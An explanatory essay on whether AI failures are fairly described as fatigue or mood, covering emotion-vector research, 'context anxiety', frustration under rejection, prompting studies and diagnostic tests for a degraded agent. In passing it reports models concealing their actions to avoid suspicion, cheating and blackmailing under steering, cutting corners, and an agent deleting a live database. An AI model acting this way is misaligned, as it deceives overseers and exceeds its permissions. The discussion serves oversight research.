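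Some of the other evidence is weaker. In one episode, "desperate" rose while Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose when it presented a wrong proof. People are often satisfied with wrong proofs, though Peiris considers the model's satisfaction an anomaly. Many desperate people also sound composed, which weakens Peiris's argument that a desperate model should sound desperate. A theory in which each situation has its own typical pattern can fit almost any result, the same fault Peiris finds with the emotional account.

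Peiris suggests testing the two accounts by measuring the emotion vectors in two episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one it wrote code that erased itself, and in the other it widened a margin of error so that its result would look less suspicious. Anthropic analyzed these episodes with a different method, which finds patterns in the model's activity without starting from a list of emotions, and found active patterns for concealment and for avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors stay flat, a monitor that looks only for desperation or panic would miss this kind of behavior.

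Goldenberg and Gross object for a different reason. They argue that an emotion must both interpret a situation and reorganize how the system deals with it, though they don't require a body or conscious feelings. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows and their decisions speed up throughout the episode. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude partly does the interpreting, though brain studies have found no fixed pattern for each human emotion, which makes Claude's consistent vectors look more like knowledge of emotion words. They see no reorganization, because each run of the model performs the same fixed sequence of computations.

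This second point may be too strong. The sequence is fixed, but a model calculates its attention weights from its current activity, so adding a vector could well change which parts of the text later layers attend to. In Mythos Preview, some negative emotions led the model to deliberate more before acting, which is at least a change in how it reaches decisions. The objection about duration is more convincing, since the vectors don't keep a state of their own from one moment to the next.

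### Context anxiety

Anthropic also saw the "desperate" vector become active deep in a coding session, when Claude noted how fast it was using its tokens. Developers already knew that Sonnet 4.5 behaved oddly in this situation. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), a thread, noted that Cognition had to rebuild its coding agent, Devin, for the model. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Cognition's finding that the model began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions as it approached the end of its context window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished, apparently because it judged that it was running out of room, even when plenty remained. Cognition said that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that it was "very precise about these wrong estimates".

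This behavior became known as *context anxiety*. To a user it would look much like fatigue, because an agent that worked carefully early in a job starts to rush and skip steps near the end.

Cognition's fix shows that something else caused the shortcuts. It switched on a test version of the model with a million-token window, but capped use at 200,000 tokens. An agent that has used 150,000 tokens has 25% of a 200,000-token window left, but 85% of a million-token window. According to Nolan, the model then stopped taking shortcuts and behaved normally again. The context could grow to the same length and the agent did the same work, so neither length nor effort can easily explain the improvement. The main difference was how much room the model appeared to have.

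This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the million-token version may have run on servers with different settings. But the result is roughly what we would expect if a false count of remaining tokens affects the model as much as a true one. Tiredness is a hard way to explain it, because an exhausted worker doesn't recover on hearing that the shift is five times longer than they thought.

Anthropic dealt with the same problem with context resets. In a post about its harness for long coding jobs, it explains that compaction wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, because an agent that continues from a summary doesn't start fresh and can remain "anxious". The harness therefore cleared the context completely and started a new agent with a written handover of the work so far and the next steps. This helped, but every reset took extra time and tokens.

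When Anthropic used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the rushing was gone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the resets "had become dead weight". They no longer solved a problem, so Anthropic dropped them and let the agent work in one continuous session, with compaction when the context grew too long. If rushing were a natural result of long work, Opus 4.5 should have rushed too, so the behavior seems to have been specific to particular models.

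"Anxiety" is a reasonable name for this behavior. It suggests that the model rushes when it expects to run out of something, and that it should stop rushing when it no longer expects to. But "the model finishes early when it estimates that little room is left" makes the same predictions and also identifies the estimate as the thing to change. Someone who thinks of the behavior as anxiety might tell the agent to relax, which would leave the estimate as it was.

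### What repeated rejection does

A user who keeps rejecting a model's answers can also produce what looks like a mood. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) gave nine models tasks that included unsolvable number puzzles, and answered each attempt with a message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another AI model then rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10.

The average score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and over 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached at least 5. One reply included the question "Why is my brain struggling?" Google's Gemini models also became distressed, which fits the earlier reports of Gemini calling itself a disgrace. For all the other models, including Claude and GPT-5.2, fewer than 1% of these conversations reached 5.

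The rise in expressed distress from turn to turn depends on the model's training, even though it looks like exhaustion. Soligo and colleagues compared three model families, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, all three were about equally likely to express distress. Afterward, Gemma was more likely to express it, and Qwen and OLMo were less likely.

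Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that finding no solution was also a success lowered its average frustration score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, although 10.5% of replies still scored at least 5. Retraining worked much better. The researchers paired 280 frustrated replies with calm replies to the same questions and trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and Gemma did no worse on tests of math and reasoning. But the number puzzles had no solution, so these results can't show whether a frustrated Gemma solves fewer problems than a calm one.

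### Overworked agents and their politics

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes the experiment that comes closest to testing what work does to a model's mood. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarize a technical document according to strict rules. The researchers varied four conditions:

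| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of unexplained rejection |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or favoritism toward a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | None mentioned, or a threat to shut down and replace poor performers |

The models then rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. After the repeated rejections, all three were more inclined to doubt the system's legitimacy. Their agreement that society needs radical restructuring changed the most. Only Sonnet 4.5 also became more favorable to labor unions and redistribution. Rude managers and unequal pay made little difference.

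The shifts were about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The researchers point out that Sonnet's largest shift was 0.6 standard deviations, which usually counts as a medium to large effect. Both descriptions are correct. If that shift was 0.3 points, the standard deviation was only half a point, so the model's answers varied little and even a small change was large by comparison.

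The experiment doesn't isolate overwork. Models in the harder condition wrote more drafts, but they also received unfair treatment and had a longer context. A group that wrote six drafts with helpful feedback would have shown whether the amount of work mattered. Researchers could also give the finished transcript to a fresh copy of the model, with only the survey left to answer. The copy should give the same range of answers, though it wrote none of the drafts.

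In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the models wrote notes for future instances of themselves, which rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised the reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents who read notes from the harder condition were also more critical of the system on average, even though their own work was easy.

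According to the article, training on human writing has taught the models how people talk after tedious and thankless work, and a context full of unexplained rejections leads them to continue in the voice of such a person. The researchers don't claim that the agents are conscious, and say it is accurate in a sense to describe them as "roleplaying". This explanation is much more modest than the article's headline, which asks whether overwork makes agents Marxist, and its statements that notes "radicalized" later agents and that the "past trauma of grind work" persists.

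This role-play account explains why the models wrote about unions and hierarchy, which have little to do with summarizing documents, and why reading a note was enough to change the answers. It doesn't explain why rude managers and unequal pay had so little effect, even though human writing is full of resentment about both. Part of the reason may be that the rejections took up so much of the conversation, whereas the models learned about the pay only after the task. But that doesn't explain the small effect of the manager's tone, which was there throughout.

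The survey measured attitudes, not the quality of work. The researchers suggest that such agents might shirk or even sabotage tasks, and they plan to study this, but the experiment doesn't show that any summaries got worse. Some of the models' writing showed that they knew they were in a study, so they may have written what the setup seemed to call for.

### Giving a chatbot an anxiety questionnaire

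Psychologists often measure moods with questionnaires, and some researchers have given these to chatbots. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) used a standard human test of current anxiety, with 20 statements such as "I am tense" whose ratings add up to a score between 20 and 80.

| Text before each statement | GPT-4's average score | Meaning of this score in people |
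|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | No or low anxiety |
| A traumatic story | 67.8 | High anxiety |
| A traumatic story and a relaxation exercise | 44.4 | Moderate to high anxiety |

A story about military combat raised the score most, to 77.2. Neutral texts had much less effect than the stories or the exercises, so the content mattered, not just the extra text.

The researchers sent GPT-4 each of the 20 statements in a separate request, with the story and any breathing exercise in front of it. GPT-4 had no record of the other 19 answers and no earlier state of distress that the exercise could have relieved. The scores show how it completes a questionnaire that follows a certain text. The researchers based the stories on first-person accounts of trauma, so "I am tense" may have been a good continuation in the narrator's voice.

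Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "state anxiety" metaphorically, though they also write about "taking Chat-GPT to therapy". They cite earlier research in which anxiety-inducing prompts made a model's biases worse, but they didn't measure biases or performance themselves. The University of Zurich, where some of them work, said in its announcement that the effect of emotional stability on performance was not yet known.

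Researchers disagree about whether such questionnaires measure anything useful in a model. *MindShift* (2025) tested the MMPI, a long personality inventory that psychologists use to assess patients, and concluded that it is valid for language models. When a prompt should have raised or lowered a trait, large models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. But this mainly shows that models answer consistently with their prompt, which an actor playing a depressed character could also do.

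A stricter test is whether the answers predict behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire based on the behavior of language models instead of human traits. The answers were stable and fell into five groups. For four of these, a model's description of itself predicted neither how people judged its behavior nor objective measures of it, and verbosity was a partial exception. The study isn't conclusive, because many of the 25 models were close relatives and the human raters agreed only modestly. It also measured lasting traits rather than passing states. Still, it is a good reason not to infer from a score of 67.8 that GPT-4 would behave differently.

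### When a mood term helps

A mood term is worth using when it predicts something that a plain description of the context doesn't. "Desperate" can meet that standard for a developer with access to the model's internals. Anthropic suggests monitoring the "desperate" vector for early warning during training and use, since it can rise while the text still looks calm. *How emotions affect LLMs*, from the Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, compares this to psychiatric monitoring.

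Users can't see the vectors, so for them the term is a guess based on the situation, much as in Dennett's intentional stance. The guess can still be useful. Someone who has asked for something impossible and rejected five attempts might ask what a desperate employee would do next, and then check whether the sixth attempt really works or only passes the tests. Human intuition also fits some of the more detailed results. In the blackmail scenarios, a moderate amount of the "anger" vector made blackmail more common, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common, as if the model had lost its inhibitions.

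But intuitions about mood fail in other cases. Positive emotions made Mythos Preview more destructive, though few people would worry about an agent in a good mood. A mood term also doesn't help predict which model will react. Seven rejections that leave Gemma in despair barely affect GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 didn't inherit Sonnet 4.5's anxiety about its context. The term is most misleading when it implies that the state will pass with time. A model's "mood" comes from the text in its context, so it can vanish in the next sentence or return unchanged when someone reopens the conversation a week later.

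## Do these explanations lead people to wrong fixes, misplaced trust or missed failures?

A mistaken explanation of a failure does harm only when someone acts on it, and sometimes not even then.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who think a model is tired or moody oversee it worse, so the evidence is indirect. Some researchers have studied how mistaken theories of thermostats and metaphors for crime affect people's decisions, but not decisions about AI. Others have tested how encouragement, tips and threats affect language models, without involving an overseer.

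### A wrong theory that keeps the house warm

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) identifies two theories of how thermostats work from interviews with Michigan residents. In the *feedback theory*, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In the *valve theory*, a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory wrong. Kempton estimated from a few small surveys that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

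Someone with the valve theory who comes home to a cold house may set the thermostat to 85 degrees and turn it down later. The furnace runs at a single speed, so the air doesn't reach 68 degrees any sooner. But the walls, the furniture and the person's clothes are still cold at that point, so a little extra heat makes the person comfortable sooner. The valve theory also correctly predicts that a lower setting at night saves fuel. One woman's husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, insisted that turning the thermostat down saved nothing because the furnace would have to reheat everything in the morning. The main drawback of the valve theory was the effort of constantly adjusting the dial, plus some fuel wasted when people forgot to turn it down.

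It is less certain that these theories controlled what people did. In Kempton's hourly records from 26 New Jersey houses, one family changed the thermostat setting at regular times of day. Another changed it almost every hour that someone was awake, which Kempton attributed to the valve theory. But Kempton had no interviews with either family, and acknowledged that members of the second might have disagreed about the temperature. In an interview, a man called Bill said he might turn the heat up high to get warm fast, as his theory implied, but sometimes held back because it felt sinful. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* later recorded radiator settings in 47 flats for a year. About half the households behaved roughly as the feedback theory predicts, and about a quarter hardly touched the controls.

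A theory that mostly works is also hard to correct. Three people told Kempton they had repeatedly failed to persuade their spouses that turning up the thermostat doesn't heat the house faster. Bill worked out the feedback theory during his interview but said seven months later that he had forgotten it. Someone who "rests" a model by opening a new chat is in a similar position, because each good answer seems to confirm that the model needed a break.

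### A beast or a virus

Calling a model tired might affect people's decisions even if it is only a figure of speech. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. All the students saw the same statistics, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. When asked what the city should do, 74% of those who read about a beast suggested enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

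Another of their experiments more closely resembled an overseer's job because people had to choose what to investigate. About 40% of those who read the beast metaphor chose the police or the prisons over schools or the economy, compared with 22% of those who read the virus metaphor. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning. If the same applies to AI, "the agent got tired" would do more harm in the first line of an incident report than in the last.

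In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments, the largest with 1,026 participants, and found no such effect. They added a neutral version, "crime is a problem", and in two experiments asked for people's preferences both before and after reading. People moved toward enforcement after reading about crime, whichever word the text used.

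Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that one answer had changed its meaning. People rated neighborhood watch programs as closer to enforcement in 2011, but closer to social reform by 2014. When the researchers counted that answer as reform, the effect reappeared in the largest of the four experiments. Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results is risky, although they had new ratings to justify it.

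They also ran a cleaner experiment with only two options, police patrols and education. Among people who read about a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read about a virus. The published analysis tested whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor, and it gives a 3.9% probability of a result this strong by chance. But the percentages imply that about 285 people read the beast version and 236 the virus version. Most people in both groups chose patrols, the answer that matched the beast metaphor, so the larger beast group raised the share of matching answers. Comparing the two groups directly gives a probability of about 8%, which is suggestive at best.

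The wider literature supports a small effect. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined experiments on political messages with a total of 34,783 participants and found that metaphors influenced beliefs and attitudes. The effects were larger when the whole message followed a metaphorical idea, such as an election as a contest, than when it only used metaphorical words. The word "tired" alone would therefore probably change few decisions. The metaphor may matter more to someone who has adopted the whole idea and expects a model to slow down, make careless mistakes and recover after a break.

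### "Take a deep breath"

Fatigue and mood explanations both suggest encouragement as a remedy. The best-known example comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, who used language models to search for good instructions. A model saw earlier instructions with their scores and wrote new ones, which the researchers scored and added to the list. These are some of the results on school math problems with PaLM 2-L, a Google model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions:

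| Instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| A longer request to work step by step, "to be sure we have the right answer" | 58.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Break this down." | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

The deep-breath instruction scored much higher than no instruction, but so did "Break this down", which contains no encouragement. The 0.3-point difference between them is well within chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. Both instructions make the model likely to write out a worked solution, and it can use those steps to reach the answer. The two requests to work step by step mean nearly the same thing, yet their scores differ by 13 points, so small changes of wording can matter a lot for reasons unrelated to motivation.

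In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) took the motivational idea more literally. They wrote 11 sentences based on psychological theories, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them to the prompts of six models. They called the method EmotionPrompt and wrote that such sentences "tapped into their intrinsic motivation". They reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on a harder set.

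The averages are much less impressive. On the first set, without worked examples in the prompt, the average score rose from 51.65 to 51.98, and GPT-4's fell from 80.75 to 78.96. With examples, the average rose by about two points. On the harder set, where 100 is the level of a human expert, the average rose from 10.16 to 10.61. Relative improvements are misleading here, because Llama 2's score rose 26-fold but only from 0.06 to 1.56.

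The 8% figure is close to the result of comparing the original prompt with the best of the 11 sentences. That comparison would look like an improvement even if none of the sentences worked. If their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 11 would be about 3.2 points above the average. On the first set, it was 3.3 points above.

Li and colleagues also asked 106 people to judge GPT-4's open-ended answers, and reported that emotional prompts improved performance, truthfulness and responsibility by an average of 10.9%. Emotional prompts may affect the style or detail of such answers more than the number of correct answers on a test. But this could happen without any motivation in the model, since people write differently when a request sounds important.

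### Politeness, tips and threats

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton business school tested such advice more thoroughly in *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025). They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 difficult science questions with different wordings, and ran each version of each question 100 times. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

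Tone had little consistent effect. When the researchers counted the questions a model got right in most of its 100 attempts, GPT-4o mini did about six points better when the prompt said "please", while GPT-4o did about four points better when it was ordered to answer. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and it disappeared under stricter standards. An instruction about how to format the answer mattered more. Without it, the share of questions GPT-4o got right every time fell by about nine points, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 12.

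Results on individual questions were very different. On one question, the success rates for the two tones were 61 points apart, and on another they were 63 points apart in the opposite direction. With 100 attempts per version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 20 points. Someone who tries "please" on a single problem can therefore see a real, repeatable improvement and then recommend it to people with other problems, where it is about as likely to hurt as to help.

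The belief that offering a model a tip improves its answers comes from a social media post. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested promises of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 for a perfect answer, and a statement that there would be no tip. In May 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. The Wharton group tested tips and threats in a report later that year and found that they generally had no significant effect on test scores, though they again changed the results on individual questions.

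The newest tests had similar results. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions in math, medicine and other subjects, such as the angry "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" Without these sentences, four models got 94% to 95% of the school math problems right. Adding them changed the scores by less than half a point in 20 of 24 cases and by 1.8 points at most. Rewording the problems themselves lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.8 points, although some of the rewording may have made the problems less clear. The emotional sentences had larger and less consistent effects on questions about social situations, where a speaker's feelings could be relevant.

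These sentences expressed the user's feelings and didn't encourage the model. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) tested encouragement, along with joy, anger and insecurity. Encouragement written by people changed accuracy by 2.2%, the largest effect in the test, while encouragement written by a language model changed it by 0.6%. That may be a real benefit, but it is much too small to fix a session that has gone wrong.

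Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. Its choices did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five tasks, and often better. They take this as evidence that emotional wording contains a weak but usable signal. But the Wharton results suggest that many changes of wording help on some questions and hurt on others. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether a program that chose among six neutral sentences might have done just as well.

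All these experiments used single questions, so they can't rule out that encouragement helps late in a long conversation. Reassurance did lower Gemma's expressed frustration, but the message also gave it useful information about the task, namely that finding no solution was a success.

### Why a pep talk seems to work

Users mostly encourage a model after a bad answer, and this alone can make encouragement look effective. Suppose a model gets a task right 60% of the time, each attempt is independent, and nothing the user says makes any difference. If the user writes "you can do this" after every failure, the next answer will still be right 60% of the time, and the user may conclude that encouragement usually works.

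Threats after failures would look as effective as encouragement, and praise after successes would look harmful because 40% of the answers that followed it would be wrong. To measure the effect of encouragement, a user would have to compare it with a neutral "try again" after similar failures.

An encouraging message does little harm by itself, but the user loses time on it while the cause of the failure remains in the context. Threats may carry a separate risk. When Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation in a scenario about its replacement, the model resorted to blackmail more often. This is a reason to test how threats affect an agent's honesty as well as its scores, although a user who threatens to replace a coding agent is not recreating that scenario.

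Going easy on a model can also make its work worse. Laban and Hayashi found that models do worse when they receive the facts of a task one message at a time. A user might cause this problem by handing over a job in small pieces, as a considerate manager might for an exhausted employee. Giving the model separate, complete tasks in separate chats avoids the problem, but someone who simply wants to be kind to the model has no reason to prefer that approach.

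### Trust after a mistake

Human-like features can help a machine keep people's trust when its advice gets worse. In three experiments published in 2016, Ewart de Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and gradually made it less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, and uncertainty made this effect stronger. When the advisers made human-like attempts to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

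That resilience is useful if a lapse is temporary, but in these experiments the advice kept getting worse. The result is only an analogy for fatigue explanations, because the researchers changed how the adviser looked and behaved rather than telling participants it was tired. The study also predates today's chatbots.

Describing a system in human terms doesn't reliably have the same effect. In 2024, Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictional AI products in either human-like or neutral language. Overall, the human-like descriptions didn't make people more likely to trust the products, and the type of product seemed to matter more than the wording. But the participants were judging products they had never used, whereas an overseer has to interpret a system's mistake.

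A fatigue explanation could also lead users to trust a model too much, because tiredness is an excuse. When a good nurse makes a mistake at the end of a double shift, colleagues don't usually conclude that the nurse is incompetent. Suppose a model fails on ten of 100 morning tasks and ten of 100 afternoon tasks. If the user blames tiredness for the afternoon failures and doesn't count them, but still counts the afternoon successes, the model seems to fail on about 5% of tasks. Its real failure rate is 10% at any time of day, so the user will trust its morning work too much.

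Excusing a model's afternoon failures as fatigue is partly justified if long conversations cause them. The model would then be more reliable in short conversations, and it would make sense to judge those separately. But the user needs to know how long the conversations were, because someone who opens a new chat after lunch has no reason to expect worse answers.

Fatigue and mood explanations could also affect who gets the blame. Saying "the agent panicked" blames the agent rather than the people who designed a system that gave it access to the live database. In the Replit case, the press quoted the agent's confession, but the company still accepted that the deletion should never have been possible and separated the databases. The mood explanation didn't let the company avoid blame there, though one case can't rule out that happening elsewhere.

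Mechanistic terms can also create misplaced trust. "It's just a bug" suggests that someone will fix the fault permanently. Google called Gemini's self-loathing replies a looping bug in August 2025, but a later Gemini model still got stuck in endless reasoning.

### What an overseer might miss

Someone who expects a model to tire will check its late work most carefully. Suppose an agent writes a ten-part report in which each part relies on all the earlier ones and has a 10% chance of introducing a new mistake. A mistake in part 1 spoils all ten parts, while a mistake in part 10 spoils only that part. The overseer has time to check four parts and corrects any mistake in them before the agent continues.

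| Parts checked | Average number of spoiled parts prevented |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.1 × (10 + 9 + 8 + 7) = 3.4 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.0 |

Checking the last four parts would be better only if each were more than 3.4 times as likely to introduce a mistake as each of the first four. That can happen, since Qwen3-8B became much more likely to fail late in long chains of arithmetic. If the parts don't depend on each other and are equally risky, it makes no difference which ones the overseer checks. An overseer who notices an inherited mistake in part 9 can also trace it back, but by then the agent has to redo most of the work.

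Researchers have observed that a model's early mistakes and guesses make its later answers worse, but there seems to be no evidence that people who believe in model fatigue neglect early work. The overseer's own fatigue is a better-established risk. Someone who reads a long transcript from start to finish in one sitting will be less attentive by the end, so they may miss late mistakes even if they expect them.

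Tired people often write carelessly, so an overseer may take clear, well-organized text as a sign that the model is still working well. A calm tone may be reassuring too, since people expect a desperate worker to sound desperate. But when researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation and this made it cheat, its reasoning was sometimes calm, so an overseer who judged it by its tone would have had no warning.

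Tone can also cause false alarms. Gemma sounded desperate over impossible number puzzles, which it would have failed even if it had stayed calm. These experiments measured what models write, not how overseers read it, so they don't show whether fatigue or mood explanations make people rely more on tone, though that is plausible.

Tiredness and bad moods pass, so someone who blames them for a failure may decide to wait, even if the fault is a lasting one. With Claude Code's idle-session bug, an hour's break could cause the problem that a user might hope the break would fix. Users who waited out the lower default effort would have waited for weeks.

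People have certainly mistaken lasting faults for temporary ones, but not necessarily because they thought the AI was tired. The effects of Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in August 2025 were at first mistaken for normal variation. That explanation is mechanistic, but it delayed the search for the bugs much as "Claude is having a bad week" could have.

The opposite mistake is to treat a temporary quirk as permanent. Anthropic needed context resets to deal with an earlier model's "context anxiety", and they were still in place when a new model no longer had the problem. Anthropic noticed because it tested the new model. A developer who believed that all models get anxious near the end of their context would have had less reason to check.

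### When the wrong explanation gives the right advice

Human terms have real advantages. "It's tired, start over" is quick to say and easy to remember, while a list of possible causes includes context length, copied mistakes, sampling, effort settings and server faults. A user in the middle of a job may reasonably prefer a rough rule that often works, as the valve theory does for people with cold houses. Whether it works depends on which remedy the user borrows from human life:

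| Remedy for a tired worker | Equivalent for a model | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Continue the same chat later | No direct benefit |
| Encouragement | Add a pep talk | Little average effect on accuracy |
| One detail at a time | Spread the instructions over many messages | Often worse answers |
| A colleague who takes over mid-task | Give another model the full transcript | Keeps old mistakes in the context |
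| A colleague who starts from a clear brief | Open a new chat with complete instructions | Often better answers |

The last remedy is easy to apply, and people who think an AI is tired may try it sooner than people who have no explanation. Mood explanations can also help when they prompt someone to check an answer given after repeated rejections.

The fatigue explanation doesn't help a user choose among these remedies, because all five are sensible ways to treat a tired person. "The old text is causing the trouble" is almost as short, and it gives the user a reason to choose the new chat over the pep talk and the lunch break, and not to paste the old text into the new chat. Both explanations fail when the cause lies elsewhere, such as in a server fault.

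To test how much the choice of words matters, researchers could give overseers the same long transcript with a mistake planted near the beginning. One group would read that the model may be getting tired, another would read that its context is getting long, and a third would get no explanation. The researchers would then record which parts each group checked, which fix they chose and whether they found the mistake.

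Such an experiment would need about 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in 2011. If the effect were as small as in their later experiment with two options, it would need about 660 per group.

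## How can an overseer find the real cause of a failure that looks like fatigue?

An overseer can find out why an AI system got worse by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the problem goes away. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sort invoices into expense categories. The agent gets 4% of the first 200 invoices wrong and 12% of the later ones, and the accountant who oversees it suspects that it is tired.

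The accountant saves everything the model has received up to invoice 200, then gives each later invoice to a separate copy of that session. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this kind of replay to diagnose agents, because a full rerun uses a lot of resources and can turn out differently for unrelated reasons.

### Seven tests

The overseer can first have the model sort the late invoices again in a fresh context that contains the full rules but none of the earlier work. If the error rate falls to 4%, something in the long session probably caused the extra errors. If it stays at 12%, the late invoices may be harder, perhaps because someone put the foreign ones last.

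Next, the accountant waits an hour and continues from the saved session to see whether rest helps. The session's text has to stay exactly the same, because an hour's break once triggered a bug in Claude Code that deleted the model's earlier reasoning.

To test the effect of length separately from that of work, the accountant opens a new session the next morning and adds neutral text, as long as the record of 200 invoices, before each late invoice. The choice of text matters a lot. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) had small open models find a four-digit code in a longer text. Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens when the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the same thing. The accountant should therefore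 also try correctly sorted invoices as filler.

Blank space is a poor substitute for neutral text. About 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's score on general knowledge questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. In the code-finding task, visible filler did not hurt performance, but hiding the same filler from the model's attention did. Du and colleagues used blank and hidden filler, so these results weaken their evidence that length alone is harmful. But Liu's code-finding test used only models with up to 3 billion parameters, and length may still hurt reasoning.

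Liu also found that Qwen2.5-1.5B could lose about half of its attention to the right statement with little harm to its performance, but performance dropped steeply when it lost more. An invoice agent could therefore do well for a long time and then get worse quickly as similar invoices pile up, which might look like exhaustion.

The fourth test is to **remove earlier errors** by correcting the wrong categories in the agent's history. The accountant can first check whether the late mistakes repeat early ones. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions and found that more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the context. Some of those matches must be chance, since the questions have few wrong options. With 40 expense categories, the same wrong choice twice would be stronger evidence that the first mistake influenced the second.

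*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff to another facility. It made the handoff correctly when researchers replaced its own replies in the history with the real ones. Replacing the replies made a difference only with a long, overly detailed prompt, not with lighter ones.

The accountant also has to correct a copy of the accounting system. Pakhomov and colleagues had agents take over tasks just after an attempted change to a database. When the change had gone through, agents succeeded at 49% of tasks if a message said it had gone through and 38% if the message said it had failed. When the change had not gone through, they succeeded at 28% if the message said it had and 45% if the message said it had failed.

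The accountant can also **restate the instructions** just before a late invoice and give other copies of the agent a neutral message of the same length. If the reminder helps and the neutral message doesn't, the agent has probably drifted from its instructions. In the experiments by Dongre and colleagues, drift sometimes resumed a few turns after a reminder, so some copies should continue for another 50 invoices to see whether it returns.

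The sixth test is to **repeat each item several times** without changing anything. If the 12% came from an unlucky stretch, the error rate will fall on any rerun, including the one after an hour's wait. Repetition also separates invoices the agent always gets wrong from those it gets wrong occasionally. But *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that ten runs of one prompt are not fully independent observations. If the results for the same invoice have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs each of 18 invoices provide about as much information as one run each of 33 different invoices.

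Finally, the accountant **compares dated versions** of the model, the harness and the settings, changing one at a time. A harness can change what the model sees partway through a job. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a run in which the harness began to shorten old material at turn 60, and the model then saw only 512 characters of a 26,684-character tool result. If the invoice agent's harness shortened the sorting rules like this around invoice 200, the agent would have to guess.

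### What each cause predicts

For each cause, the table gives the expected error rate on the late invoices if that cause is the only one. A rate of 12% means that the test makes no difference, and 4% means that it removes the problem.

| Cause | Fresh context | Wait an hour | Neutral text, next morning | Earlier errors removed | Rules restated | Unchanged repeat | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
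| Fatigue | 12% | 4% | 4% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Length of context | 4% | 12% | 12% | 12% | Unclear | 12% | 12% |
| Similar invoices in context | 4% | 12% | 4% | 12% | Unclear | 12% | 12% |
| Copied errors | 4% | 12% | 4% | 4% | Unclear | 12% | 12% |
| Drift from the rules | 4% | 12% | Unclear | 12% | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| Harness cuts the rules | 4% | 12% | Unclear | 12% | 4% | 12% | 4% |
| Model or setting changed mid-session | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 4% |
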